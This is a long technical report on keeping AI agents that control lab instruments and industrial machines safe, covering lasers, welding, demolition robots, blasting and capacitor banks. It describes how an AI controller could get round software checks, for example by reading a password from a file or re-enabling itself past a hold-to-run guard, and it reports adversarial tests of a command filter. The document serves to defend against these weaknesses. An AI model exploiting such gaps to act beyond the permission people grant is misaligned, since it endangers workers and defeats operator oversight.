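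### The agent as a fallible operator

The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, uses AI agents on some of its instruments. Drawing on that experience, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating an agent as a "fallible operator" and not as a safety controller, because a model can misinterpret the rules in its prompt.

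They want the device's firmware or the control system to limit movement, speed, exposure and command rate, and to block dangerous combinations of states. Where that is impossible, fixed code in the tools the agent calls should enforce the limits. A request outside the limits must fail before it reaches the hardware. The facility's existing machine-protection systems and the human operator keep final authority.

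Du and colleagues also recommend high-level tools. To take an image, the agent supplies a location and a step size, and a tested program moves the motors, controls the shutter and reads the detector. If the agent issued these commands separately, the designer would have to consider every order in which they might arrive, and five commands can arrive in 120 orders.

They consider a dedicated gateway between the agent's computer and the control system the most robust place to limit writing. The gateway lets the agent read by default but write only to the channels a task needs. The restriction applies to any program the agent uses, including a script it has written. In the laser cell, the gateway should likewise run on its own computer, under an account that the AI controller cannot use.

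A gateway has no effect on commands that take another route. Some of the facility's instruments have a queue that runs one operation at a time, so the queue refuses an agent's command to move a motor during a measurement. Du and colleagues call this a safety interlock, but it is a software limit. They acknowledge that the queue cannot detect an operator moving the motor by hand or a second program contacting it directly.

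The tool that connects agents to this queue also has no human approval step, because its designers left approval to the agent's own software. If someone connects an agent whose software lacks that step, the hardware moves without review.

Osprey, a framework for AI agents at particle accelerators, combines several kinds of protection. Hellert (2026), in *Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control*, describes four layers:

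1. The model writes code as text in an isolated environment, with no direct access to the control system.
2. People approve plans, code or individual write commands.
3. A separate program checks every write command against a list of permitted channels, value bounds and rate limits.
4. Scripts run in restricted environments behind network gateways.

The accelerator at the Advanced Photon Source has a single control system with a few million channels, and every instrument in the facility depends on it. Most of the Osprey deployment there can only read data. Agents can change settings only in well-defined measurement procedures, such as a magnet scan in the injector. Osprey does not yet prevent two agents from changing the same part of the machine at once. This has not caused practical problems, but Du and colleagues expect the facility to need such a safeguard as agents gain more autonomy.

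One mistake could defeat two of the four layers that Hellert calls independent. If the facility's records give a magnet the wrong name, the approver sees the wrong name and the checking program applies the wrong limits.

### Commands that pass every check

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling mistake of this kind in a laboratory that makes X-ray mirrors. The researchers had an AI agent write recipes for a sputtering machine, which deposits thin films in a vacuum chamber. The machine's configuration had swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves, so a recipe could match the configuration and still open the wrong valve. The safety software could not detect this, but one of the researchers found the mistake before the agent used the real machine.

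The safety software is otherwise well designed. A first-tier access key lets an agent inspect the machine. A second-tier key also lets it upload and run recipes, and a third-tier key also lets it send commands directly to devices. The control application checks the key again for every command.

It also applies the same interlocks to the agent as to the operator panels, so any interlock that blocks an action from the panel also blocks the agent's equivalent command. The laboratory then has only one set of rules to maintain. The recipe checker refuses by default. If its rules are not loaded, it reports that it cannot verify the recipe.

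Even so, one recipe ran to the end on an empty holder, because the operator had forgotten to insert the glass and the machine has no sensor to detect it. Another passed without warnings and produced two mirrors whose repeating layers were about 20% too thick, mainly because carbon built up faster than the laboratory's records indicated. The agent needed two rounds of measurement and correction to bring the error down to 0.79%. In the laser cell, each round would use up another sheet.

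The agent could also be wrong about what the machine was doing. The software reported success as soon as it accepted a command. If an interlock later refused the command, the refusal appeared only in the log. The software also accepted one badly formatted command to a power supply and then discarded it without a record, so the supply stayed off. An abort command returned immediately, but the full shutdown took about 30 seconds.

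Penkov and colleagues therefore recommend reading the machine's state after every command. If the connection drops, the agent should check the state before resending the command, because the machine may already have carried it out. In the laser cell, a sensor should confirm that the beam is off, since the gateway logs only the commands it sent.

The study's list of 16 defects is useful for anyone building a similar system. But nobody tried to break the safety software on purpose, and Penkov owns the company that sells it.

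### Simulating a command before permitting it

High-level tools are too restrictive if the agent has to invent new procedures. At Duke University, an agent writes its own control code for an experiment that traps individual charged atoms and manipulates them with lasers. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent write code freely but requires every command it runs to carry a token, a digital permission valid only for that exact command.

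The agent can reach the experiment only through a filter program, which handles a new script in this order:

1. It scans the text for known kinds of misuse.
2. It runs the script on a separate computer, with software models in place of the real devices, and records every operation.
3. It compares each frequency, voltage and pulse with the limits that the operator has set for that device.
4. If one value is out of bounds, it blocks the script. If a device has no listed limits or the simulation cannot reach a clear result, it blocks the script and refers it to a person.
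5. If every operation passes, it issues a token and forwards the command, which uses up the token.

The token cannot authorise a different command, and two commands sent at the same time cannot share it. If the agent changes a single number in the script, it needs a new token. The token resembles the operator's confirmation in the laser cell, except that a program grants it and no person looks at the plan.

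The filter stores scripts that have passed, so an identical script gets a new token without another simulation. When operators tighten a limit, they have to cancel those earlier approvals by hand. Automatic cancellation would be safer for irreversible actions, since someone who has just found a limit too loose may not think of the old approvals.

#### Human tokens and withheld hardware

Sensitive actions need a token from a person, especially actions that could irreversibly damage the hardware. For example, switching off the trap's electric field releases all the trapped atoms. Instruments that the simulation does not cover also need human tokens. A human token can allow several uses and remains valid across sessions until someone revokes it. That saves time in an experiment with many repetitions, but it would be a poor rule for the laser cell, where every sheet needs its own confirmation.

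Some hardware is off limits to the agent altogether. A device that releases oxygen into the vacuum chamber appears in the simulation, but the filter rejects any script that uses it. The oven that supplies the atoms has a separate power supply and cable, and the agent has no interface to it.

The oven has the stronger protection because that protection does not depend on a correct entry in the filter's configuration. The laser cell's reset button follows the same principle.

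#### Branches that depend on a measurement

A simulation has no access to future measurement results, so the Duke filter treats the light detector's photon count as always zero. It therefore follows only one path through any script whose steps depend on the count.

The laser cell would have the same problem with a plan that checks each cut with a camera and repeats it at higher power if the metal has not separated. If the simulated camera always shows a clean cut, the simulation never includes a second pass. Simulating every path is also impractical. With two outcomes per cut, *n* cuts give 2ⁿ paths, or more than a million for 20 cuts. If the laser repeats a cut until the camera shows success, the number of paths has no fixed limit.

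Wang and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to scripts whose hardware operations do not depend on measurements, and the filter rejects scripts in which it detects such a dependence. This restriction has little effect on their work, because their calibration scripts fix all operations before the first measurement. The laser cell can adopt the same rule. If a cut fails, the plan ends, and the AI controller must submit a new one for simulation and confirmation. A laser power limit in the driver adds protection, because it applies whichever path the program takes.

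#### What the adversarial tests found

Wang and colleagues tested the filter with 1,932 scripts, many of them written to get around it, and about 250 further tests of its internal interfaces. The filter blocked every intended action that exceeded a configured limit. It also approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control group. If those scripts are typical, the true rate of false alarms is probably below 0.5%, low enough that staff have little reason to bypass the filter.

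The filter's designers built it to catch honest mistakes, and it does so reliably, but it isn't guaranteed to stop a determined attacker. Wang and colleagues plan to replace its list of banned code with a list of permitted code. The filter also checks only whether a script stays within the hardware's limits, so a meaningless experiment can pass, just as a mirrored bracket could in the laser cell.

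### Why the gateway cannot replace the interlock

Software limits can be wrong. If someone types 4,000 millimetres instead of 400 as the edge of the permitted area, the gateway will enforce the wrong limit. People can also change the limits. A supervisor might raise the power limit for one thick sheet and forget to lower it again. And a command can bypass the gateway if a technician connects a laptop directly to the control system to diagnose a fault.

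In all three cases, the contactors stay open until the operator confirms, and they open again if someone opens the door. The hardware therefore has to meet the required performance level without relying on the gateway. The gateway should also fail closed, so that a crash blocks new commands.

### When a file of limits becomes a safety component

Anyone who writes limits for an AI-controlled machine may take on legal duties. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* argues that a Model Hardware Standard file performs a safety function if it restricts a robot arm's speed and angles. The file may therefore be a regulated safety component under the European Union's machinery regulation.

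The argument is convincing when people's safety depends on the limit. Suppose a file caps the arm's speed at 250 millimetres per second so that someone beside it can step away, and the risk assessment relies on that cap. If the file is wrong, the person is more likely to be hurt. The argument is much weaker for a cap that only reduces wear on the gears.

Using AI does not by itself make a manufacturer's own declaration insufficient for such a file, although The Next Web also suggests that it may be. The strictest category covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour, which a fixed number does not have. This holds even if an AI agent helped to write the file, but a person should then check each limit against the machine's manual.

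A workshop can avoid much of the uncertainty by keeping the 250 millimetre limit in the arm's assessed safety controller and setting the driver file to 200. The driver then rejects most excessive commands before the safety controller has to act. If someone deletes the file or enters the wrong number, the arm still cannot exceed the speed the risk assessment relies on.

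## Cutting and welding machines

The laser cell's contactors make a good interlock because they cut off nearly all the energy that could hurt someone. On a saw, switching off the supply leaves the blade spinning, and on a waterjet cutter it leaves the water in the pipes under extreme pressure. The designer therefore has to trace each process from the request to the hazardous energy and find the part that releases it.

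| Process | What must be true | Who confirms | What releases the energy | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser cutting in an enclosure | Door shut, nobody inside, right sheet clamped | Operator, per sheet | Contactors, then a shutter | The shutter closes and the contactors open |
| Handheld laser welding | Torch tip on the part, bystanders outside the laser area | Welder, with a two-stage trigger | Laser source | The welder releases the trigger or lifts the torch |
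| Robot arc welding or plasma cutting | Torch at the right joint or line, gas flowing, screens closed | Operator, per workpiece | Contactor feeding the power source | The contactor opens, but the metal stays hot |
| Sawing | Workpiece clamped, guard locked | Operator, per workpiece | Motor contactor | A brake stops the blade before the guard unlocks |
| Pressing | Hands clear, right die fitted | Operator, often with a two-hand control | Clutch or hydraulic valve | A brake stops the ram and a block holds it |
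| Waterjet cutting | Door shut, right sheet clamped | Operator, per sheet | Valve at the nozzle | The nozzle valve closes and another valve drains the pipes |

### Laser cutting

The cell's 6 kW source belongs to Class 4, the most dangerous class of laser. IEC's *BS EN 60825-1:2014* (2014), the British edition of the international laser safety standard, requires four controls on every Class 4 system:

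- a removable key, without which no laser radiation is accessible
- a remote interlock connector, a pair of terminals that brings the accessible radiation down to a low-hazard class when the circuit between them opens
- a manual reset, so that the beam cannot resume by itself after the connector has interrupted it or the mains has failed for more than five seconds
- a permanently attached beam stop, or another built-in means of ending the emission

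The cell's door switch can act through the connector as well as through the contactors. The standard counts a computer password as a key, so an AI controller that finds the password in a file could unlock the laser. The standard also accepts an electrical switch as a beam stop. United States law, in eCFR's *Laser products*, is stricter and requires the beam stop to be separate from the key, the mains connector and the switches of the laser's energy source. The laser cell should have a metal key and a shutter that works independently of the contactors.

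A safety shutter is a metal flag or mirror that moves into the beam's path and diverts the beam into a cooled absorber. A spring closes the shutter when its current stops. The shutter lets the source stay warm between sheets and reduces wear on the contactors, but it can stick or burn through. The safety relay checks it using two sensors, one at each end of its travel. If the relay cuts the shutter's current and the "closed" sensor does not respond within, for example, a tenth of a second, the relay opens the contactors.

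A laser cell's enclosure matters as much as its switches. A finished cell can count as Class 1, the safest laser class, if its housing contains the beam without human intervention, even during a foreseeable single fault. A robot arm can point the cutting head at the wall, so a wire fence is not enough. The cell needs solid, light-tight panels that withstand the beam for as long as a fault could last, or a detector that shuts off the laser before a panel burns through.

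Because the operator can walk into the cell, IEC also requires a warning that anyone inside can see or hear, and a way for them to prevent the laser from starting, such as a personnel key that the operator takes in. If people are likely to enter during operation, the designer must also prevent emission while they are there, for example with pressure-sensitive mats or infrared detectors.

Commercial laser interlocks follow a similar order. The controller described in Lasermet's *ICS-6 Instruction Manual* (2021) has a key lock and an "Arm Laser" button, which works once the doors are shut and the other safety conditions hold. RLI's *AE-40 Manual* tells the operator to check first that people are clear and wearing protective eyewear. Neither sequence includes a check of the AI controller's plan, which the operator has to confirm separately.

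### Handheld laser welders

The Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Material processing with lasers* (2025) calls handheld laser welders very dangerous because they have no housing around the beam. The American Welding Society's *Handheld Laser Welding Safety* describes controls that partly compensate for this. The operator has to pull a two-stage trigger, and a contact circuit enables the laser only while the torch tip touches the part. A light sensor then measures the glow of the weld plasma, and the equipment shuts off the laser if the glow is too weak. Another circuit checks the fibre connection between the torch and the laser source.

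Not every welding machine has all of these features. The American Welding Society's *Getting a Grip on Handheld Laser Safety* lists the contact circuit as optional. A new ISO standard for handheld laser machines came out in 2026. It mainly moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, according to Electro Optics' *New ISO handheld laser safety standard shifts responsibility from user to designer*.

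Contact sensing is a much weaker safeguard if a workshop mounts one of these torches on a robot, because the AI controller can press the tip against the wrong part as easily as the right one. If a relay on the robot also replaces the trigger, the AI controller can meet both conditions itself. The hardware permission then has to come from a control outside the robot that a person operates.

### Arc welding and plasma cutting

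An arc welding robot can hurt someone with its moving arm or its arc, so each needs separate permission. Safe torque off controls the arm's motion. A contactor feeding the welding power source, or a safety-rated enable input if the source has one, controls the arc.

Separate permissions make a dry run possible. With the power source off, the arm slowly traces the seam while the operator watches, and the operator confirms the weld only if the torch follows the right joint. But the arc should still depend on the arm. If the arm stops with the arc burning, the torch melts a hole in one spot, so a motion fault has to end the arc:

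arc = command AND hardware permission AND arm running normally

The dependence runs one way only. When the arc goes out, the arm can still move the torch clear of the work.

Plasma cutters need the same arrangement. They apply a few hundred volts before the main arc starts, and many can strike a pilot arc inside the nozzle without touching the workpiece, so a contact check would not stop them from firing. The arc dies almost at once after the contactor opens, but the power source's capacitors can stay charged for longer, and the cut edge can still burn someone minutes later.

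### Saws, presses and waterjets

A spinning circular saw blade stores kinetic energy *E* = ½*Iω*², where *I* is the blade's moment of inertia and *ω* is its angular speed. A solid steel blade 500 millimetres across and 4 millimetres thick, turning at 3,000 revolutions per minute, holds about 9.5 kilojoules. The 6 kW laser delivers that much energy in 1.6 seconds.

Suppose a machine's blade takes 15 seconds to stop after the power is cut, and an operator can open the guard and reach the blade in three. If opening the guard only cuts the motor's power, the operator could lose a finger during the remaining 12 seconds. The guard needs a lock that holds until a sensor shows that the blade has stopped. A 20-second timer would be cheaper, but it would release the guard too early once the brake had worn out and the blade took longer to stop.

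In a mechanical press, an air-operated clutch connects a heavy flywheel to the ram. The permission should act on two valves that supply the clutch, rather than on the motor's contactor, because the flywheel keeps turning between strokes. Air should reach the clutch only when both valves have switched, so that a single stuck valve cannot start a stroke. The ram can also fall under its own weight after a stop, so it needs a solid block beneath it whenever someone reaches into the die.

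Waterjet cutters commonly work at around 4,000 bar. At that pressure, water shrinks by more than a tenth, and each litre stores roughly 20 kilojoules. Closing the nozzle valve ends the cut, but the pipes stay pressurised even after the pump stops. A spring should open a drain valve if the valve loses power, and the door should stay locked until a sensor shows that the pressure has gone.

### What ISO 10218 asks of a robot cell

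ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in new editions in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot but leaves the added hazards of welding, laser cutting and machining to Part 2 (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025). A certificate for the arm does not cover a laser mounted on it, because a "robot application" under Part 2 includes the tool and the intended use (Machine Design, *Warning! Explicit Content*).

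iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* covers hazardous energy, power loss, failed components, and interlocks on starting and restarting. For the laser cell, the designer has to work out what the beam, the arm and the clamps each do when the mains fails and when somebody presses stop. Part 2 also covers single-point control, where only one control station at a time can start the robot. While a technician has control at the door, a start command from the AI controller must have no effect.

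The new editions also contain a "normal stop", which IBF Solutions says should happen safely, for example without dropping the load, and should reduce misuse of the emergency stop. The laser cell's cancel button fits this idea well, because it gives operators a gentle way to stop a doubtful job and so less reason to hesitate.

Like European law, Part 1 of ISO 10218 calls for a lockable mode selector. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, access codes can replace the selector. But an AI controller could obtain a code, so a metal key is again the better choice.

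In automatic mode, the robot runs its program while guards and door switches protect people. After the operator presses start once, the robot can make 200 cuts, load the next program and make 200 more. A restart interlock prevents the robot from restarting by itself after someone opens the door, but it does not interrupt a run if the door stays closed. As under the European regulation, the workshop would have to add any pause to confirm a plan itself.

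### Confirming each cut, each sheet or each batch

The laser cell's figures are the same as before: 40 sheets of 200 cuts in an eight-hour shift, one wrong plan in 500, a 20-second check that catches half of the wrong plans, €400 a sheet and €60 an hour for the operator. Checking all 8,000 cuts for 20 seconds each would take more than 44 hours, so the table allows two seconds per cut.

A batch here is ten identical sheets cut with one fixed program. In the last row, the operator also spends three minutes measuring the first sheet before releasing the other nine, which catches nine in ten of the errors the first check missed.

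| Confirmation | Checks per shift | Minutes per shift | Average loss per shift from wrong plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cut | 8,000 | 267 | Up to €32 |
| Each sheet | 40 | 13 | €16 |
| Each batch | 4 | 1.3 | €16 |
| Each batch, first sheet measured | 4, plus 4 measurements | 13 | €3 |

Confirming each cut uses more than half the shift, and at two seconds a time the operator would probably catch very little.

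On average, the workshop would lose as much money by confirming each batch as by confirming each sheet, because there are a tenth as many plans to confirm but each mistake ruins ten times as much steel. It would lose €400 about once in 25 shifts with sheet confirmation, and €4,000 about once in 250 shifts with batch confirmation. Measuring the first sheet takes 12 minutes longer than a plain batch check and saves about €13, so the two methods cost nearly the same overall. A workshop that cannot afford to lose ten sheets at once should measure the first sheet.

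Batch confirmation also needs different equipment. Opening the laser cell's door to change a sheet cancels the approval, so each sheet needs its own press. To run ten sheets on one approval, the workshop would need an automatic loader, stops that put every sheet in the same place, and a hardware counter that opens the contactors after the tenth. The AI controller would also have to run the approved program unchanged on every sheet.

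It is usually best to require a separate confirmation for each item that one mistake could ruin. For stock sheets, this means one confirmation per sheet. A single bad weld can scrap a pipe, so a pipe shop would confirm each critical weld, which takes four minutes in total for a shift with 12 of them.

### AI-planned systems in use

Welding robots that plan their own work are now used in production. Xinhua's *At your service* (2026) reported in July that a Chinese startup's AI welding robot was working in more than ten factories that make ships, steel structures and bridges. In the United States, Path Robotics launched an AI model called Obsidian in September 2025. According to Shortt's *In America, the Dawn of Physical AI for Manufacturing*, it scans every seam, plans the weld in real time and adjusts as conditions change.

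Other industries are moving more slowly. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, is developing an autonomous AI welding system for nuclear work, where people still operate the machines that make many safety-related welds. HD Hyundai was still developing its humanoid welding robot for shipyards in March 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai Moving Forward with Humanoid Welding Robot for Shipyards* (2026).

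Climate Control News' *Robotic welding gets intelligent* (2026) reports equipment maker ESAB's account of its ROBBI AI system, which puts a welding torch on a small robot arm. The operator places the system at or near the joint, enters the limits from the approved welding procedure and starts the weld. The AI then identifies the joint, generates the path and adjusts the movement and welding settings as it goes. It can stop if it detects a condition that could spoil the weld.

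The operator therefore starts the weld before the AI has planned it, and so approves the place and the procedure but not the path. That may be enough for a single joint that the operator has just set up, since the procedure limits the settings and the main remaining danger is welding the wrong seam. This approval is a weaker safeguard when several parts lie on the table. ESAB could add a pause after the scan, show the chosen seam on the part itself and require a second press before the power source can deliver current.

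Because the AI changes the exact path during the weld, a person can approve only bounds beforehand, such as a particular seam, a maximum deviation of three millimetres and a range of current. Hardware can enforce some of these bounds. A timer can end an overlong weld, and a current monitor can open the contactor if the current leaves its range. ESAB relies on its own software to help keep the AI within the approved procedure, and says this reduces the risk of a weld outside it. The system also learns from completed welds, so a workshop needs to repeat its checks as the behaviour changes.

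HSG Laser (2026) launched AI CutPilot for laser cutting at a trade fair in October. The company promises less trial work and more parts that are right first time, but does not say in its announcement who confirms a cut. Trial cuts on scrap also give a person a chance to catch a bad setting, so a workshop that makes fewer of them has a greater need for a check before it cuts the first real sheet.

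### Fire and the hot-work permit

A spark from a weld can lodge in sawdust, insulation or an extraction duct and smoulder long after the arc goes out. By then the door is shut, the contactors are open and every interlock switch shows a safe state. Workplaces manage this delayed harm with rules for hot work, which is work that produces sparks, flame or enough heat to start a fire.

American rules distinguish designated hot-work areas from other places. NIST's *Fire Prevention During Welding, Cutting and Other Hot Work* (2025) allows hot work only in designated areas or in places approved by a permit-authorising individual. Fast Fire Watch Guards, a company that supplies fire watches, explains that OSHA requires an inspection and authorisation outside designated areas but does not require a standard paper form.

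The person who signs a hot-work permit must inspect the site in person. Coggno's *Hot Work Permit System* explains that, under the 2024 edition of the US hot-work standard, the inspection includes checking that the sprinklers work and that combustible items have been moved at least 35 feet (11 metres) away. Under Microsoft's *Hot Work Safety Program*, the hot-work operator cannot authorise the job. This is a form of dual approval in which the authoriser has information the operator may not have, such as what lies behind the wall.

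A fixed laser or welding cell can be a designated area, so it does not need a new permit for each job. A mobile robot does not have this advantage. In April 2026 Path Robotics launched Rove, which Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes as Obsidian combined with a four-legged robot that walks to workpieces too large to move. Rove has no cell door to fit with an interlock switch, and someone has to inspect each new place it works in a half-built ship because the cables, paint and insulation differ.

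A fire watch stays after the work to look for smouldering material. NFPA's *Hot Work Permit* (2018) requires the watch during the work, through any breaks and for at least an hour afterwards, while Louisiana State University requires at least half an hour afterwards. Under the NFPA form, a robot that welds for 16 hours without a human welder therefore still needs people on watch for at least 17 hours.

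A workshop can tie the permit to the interlock by keeping the key to the welding power source with the permit form. The authorising person hands over the key after the inspection and takes it back when the permit expires, so the AI controller cannot strike an arc in a place nobody has approved. According to the form, the job may also need a watch in adjoining areas, above and below. Each person on watch should have a stop button, because someone on the far side of a steel wall cannot see the robot or reach its controls.

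## Demolition machines, blasting and high-energy discharge

A demolition robot is a tracked machine with stabilizing outriggers and a three-part hydraulic arm that carries a breaker (a hydraulic hammer) or a shear. Each blow changes the structure the robot is working on. The operator walks nearby with a remote control strapped to the waist, so safety depends mainly on that control and on where the operator stands.

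### How the remote control enables a demolition robot

The Swedish manufacturer Brokk (2018) calls its main safeguard a lever gate. The control levers receive operating voltage only after the operator presses an enabling switch with every lever in neutral. If the levers then stay in neutral for three seconds, the circuit opens and they lose voltage again. The operator has to release the switch before using it again, so taping it down does not bypass the safeguard.

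When the control starts up, it also locks any function whose lever is already off centre. This protection is weaker once the machine is operating. It still covers a broken cable, but a faulty lever sensor can cause a movement that nobody commanded.

After two minutes without a command, the machine blocks radio signals until someone switches the power to its electronics off and on. Each remote control also has an identity code, so only the matching machine obeys it. Both features prevent an operator from starting the wrong machine on a site with several. The code has no effect when a cable connects the control to the machine.

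Husqvarna's *Operator′s manual* for the DXR 140 describes a similar three-second safeguard. The machine's enabling button takes effect on release, like the confirmation button in the laser cell. After three seconds of inactivity, a valve returns the hydraulic flow to the tank, so no pressure reaches the cylinders.

Brokk fits a comparable valve on only some models. On the others, the stop button switches off the motor and the machine freezes in position, but its hoses can stay under pressure. If a hose on the arm then bursts, the arm can drop quickly.

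### Two injuries in Washington State

*Workers Severely Injured Using Demolition Robots*, a Washington State Department of Labor & Industries alert based on preliminary data, describes two accidents with these machines.

In the first, an operator was taking down a heating and ventilation system with a shear. He wore the machine's wired remote control at his waist. After repositioning the machine, he had to move its power cable before he could lower the outrigger. While reaching for the cable, he knocked the control into the machine, which could still move because he had not engaged its emergency stop. The outrigger pinned him against a wall.

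He tried to free himself and lost consciousness. A co-worker found him slumped over the machine and tried the remote control, but the machine did not move. Others cut the power and tried to push the machine away with a skid-steer loader. They got him out after several attempts. His chest injuries kept him off work for months. He was an experienced operator who usually had a partner but was alone that day.

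The second operator was chipping concrete with a breaker, standing in a tight space between the machine and an excavation wall. When he pressed harder on the tip, the front outrigger rose off the ground. The machine lurched forward and the outrigger came down on his foot, breaking bones and damaging nerves. He raised the outrigger again with the remote control.

The worker had 23 years of experience in construction but had used the machine for only five days. His employer's hazard analysis covered the swing of the arm but not the outriggers. Husqvarna warns that hammering can lift a machine and bring it down hard on an outrigger.

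### What arming or presence detection would have changed

A separate arming step would probably have prevented the first accident, but only if the machine had disarmed itself before the operator reached for the cable, rather than staying armed for the whole job. The arming switch would also have had to be far enough from the levers that one knock could not operate both.

The department does not name the machine's make or say whether it had a three-second guard. Such a guard would have failed if the bump came within three seconds of the last lever movement or also pressed the enabling switch.

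Arming would not have helped the second operator, who was running the breaker on purpose. Presence detection could have helped both men by blocking the tracks, the outriggers and the breaker while anyone was within reach. The department recommends considering a proximity warning based on radio tags, but a warning is weaker than a block because both men already knew they were next to the machine.

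An interlock that blocks movement can also trap someone. If a detector had cut all hydraulic power in the second accident, the operator could not have lifted the outrigger off his foot. The detector should therefore leave one control active, which raises the outriggers slowly and only while someone holds it.

Detectors also have blind spots. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes the death of a warehouse worker in 2015. A driverless forklift had stopped because its sensors detected an obstruction, probably a torn piece of plastic. The worker apparently removed it while bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the sensor's path. The forklift resumed automatically and the forks came down on him. A machine should therefore never restart on a clear sensor reading alone; someone has to check the area and press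 a reset first.

An AI controller removes the risk of someone bumping the remote control, but it also defeats the three-second guard. The guard works because people let go of the levers when they turn to something else. A program that sends commands several times a second never pauses long enough to trigger the guard, and if it also generates the enabling signal, it can re-enable itself after a pause. The hardware permission therefore has to come from a person outside the risk zone. It should act on the valve that drains the hydraulic pressure, and it should expire after a short time limit that only that person can renew.

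### AI control of demolition machines in 2026

AI now controls some excavators on working sites, but the demolition robots on sale are still mostly remote-controlled. Brokk's January 2026 announcement of a new model, *A Decade Later, the Evolution Continues*, describes the company as a leader in remote-controlled demolition. Brokk also advertises its robots with the words "One operator. One machine."

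The closest research concerns rock breakers, fixed hydraulic hammers that break up oversized rocks in mines. People operate them remotely, often from many kilometres away. In *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints*, Leiva, Canales and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on about 68 minutes of recordings of a person driving a mini-excavator with a hammer attached. The controller only positions the hammer and does not decide when to strike.

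On the real machine, the best version came within 12 centimetres of the target, at nearly the right angle, in 99 of 100 trials, which is accurate enough to break a rock. But the hammer left its permitted workspace in seven of those trials. A second controller, which planned its movements with the same learned model, left the workspace in about 1% of simulated trials and 20% of real ones. Leiva and colleagues had switched off all other safety measures to test the controllers alone, so a finished product should do better. Even so, the gap between simulated and real results means that a good record in simulation cannot justify removing a hardware limit on the arm's reach.

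Autonomy is further along in earthmoving. *Develon reaches new milestone in autonomous earthmoving* (Cosgrove, 2026) reported in June that an AI-driven excavator was digging a 300-metre trench at a former Swiss quarry, with nobody in the cab or at a remote control. A technical supervisor oversees it on the owner's private land. In November the Chinese manufacturer Zoomlion showed an excavator run by a model that turns images and instructions into movements, according to Dir.bg's *Китай представи автономен багер с 3D зрение и сантиметрова прецизност*. It loaded material, built walls and aligned pipes, and had electronic boundaries and collision warnings.

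People keep more control where the work is more dangerous or less predictable. The Construction Index's *Kobelco tests remote excavation system in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Kobelco used teleoperation when it tested debris clearance near Kyiv. Engineers are building a test excavator with grippers and cutters for the drums of radioactive waste in Germany's Asse II mine. The operator guides the tool to a spot and the machine calculates the path, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *Automated Retrieval System Will Recover 126,000 Barrels of Nuclear Waste*. RRLab's *HumanTech* describes a European pilot of remotely controlled demolition in which a robot is meant to receive a drilling position and find it using a digital model of the building.

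*A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) defends this division of work, arguing that full autonomy is brittle for tasks such as disassembly and drilling because structures vary so much, and that controlling every movement by hand overloads the operator.

Language models can already draft a machine's demolition plan. *Research on intelligent generation of structural demolition suggestions based on multi-model collaboration* (2025) includes a model's safety rules for demolishing a steel structure, such as working from the top down, layer by layer. These rules are sensible, but they do not establish whether a particular wall supports the floor above. If the same AI controller writes the plan and runs the breaker, one misread drawing can bring down the wrong wall. A structural engineer should confirm which elements are load-bearing before the breaker gets hydraulic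 pressure. The arm can move without this confirmation if the breaker is off and nobody is within reach.

### Blasting

Blasting used separate permissions long before robotics did, and commercial electronic systems build them into the equipment. Crews check the installed circuits with a tester that cannot supply enough energy to fire a detonator, so neither a confused operator nor a software fault in the tester can cause a blast. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, allows blasters to test the circuits of charged holes only with instruments designed for that purpose.

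A separate unit fires the blast and works only with a key, a coded token or a password. The blaster, the qualified person in charge, holds the key, token or password while people are still working near the charges. OSHA also puts the blaster in charge of the firing unit and forbids anyone else to connect it.

Arming and firing are separate steps. Arming readies the system and typically runs a last check for faults. Firing requires another deliberate act, often pressing two buttons at once. If the blaster does not fire within a set time, the system disarms and the sequence has to start again. The time-out matters because someone may have entered the area since the blaster last confirmed it was empty.

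OSHA's construction rules require a minute of long warning signals five minutes before the blast signal, which is a series of short signals one minute before the shot. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second can cover 84 metres in that minute, so a siren cannot replace guards on the access routes. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American mines, requires guards or barricades on every route into the blast area. If every guard has to report before the blaster arms the system, any guard can stop the blast by not reporting.

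Explosives that fail to fire can still be dangerous. After a suspected misfire with electronic detonators, the mine rules require everyone to stay out for at least 30 minutes, or longer if the manufacturer says so. On construction sites, the all-clear comes only after someone has inspected the area.

An AI controller can help with planning or watch the cameras for people, and it can be allowed to withhold arming. It should have no connection that could arm or fire, which puts both commands in the "never available" class. A camera picture with no people in it should not count as a guard's report, because someone could be hidden behind a rock.

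### Capacitor banks

Capacitor banks can form metal with a magnetic pulse or power a research magnet. The energy in a bank with capacitance *C* at voltage *V* is

*E* = ½*CV*²

A 1-millifarad capacitor bank charged to 10 kilovolts stores ½ × 0.001 × 10,000² = 50,000 joules, or 50 kJ. Because the energy depends on the square of the voltage, an AI controller that charges the bank to 10% above the intended voltage stores 21% more energy. A hardware voltage limit on the charger can prevent this.

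Cutting the supply leaves all 50 kJ in the bank. The charge then drains through whatever resistance *R* connects the terminals, and the voltage falls as

*V*(*t*) = *V*₀ × e^(−*t*/*RC*)

The bank's voltage falls from *V*₀ to *V* in time *t* = *RC* × ln(*V*₀/*V*). With a 1-kilohm resistor, *RC* is one second, so the bank falls from 10,000 to 50 volts in ln(200) ≈ 5.3 seconds and then holds 1.25 joules.

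| Path for the charge | Resistance | Time to fall to 50 V |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage inside the capacitors only | 10 MΩ (illustrative) | 14.7 hours |
| Permanently connected bleed resistor | 100 kΩ | 8.8 minutes |
| Switched dump resistor | 1 kΩ | 5.3 seconds |

If a technician relies only on the supply switch and opens the cabinet an hour later, the bank in the first row is still at about 7,000 volts. A bleed resistor is a useful backup because it has no switch that can fail, but it wastes 1 kilowatt whenever the bank is fully charged. A 1 kilohm resistor would waste 100 kilowatts, so it needs a switch that connects it only to discharge the bank.

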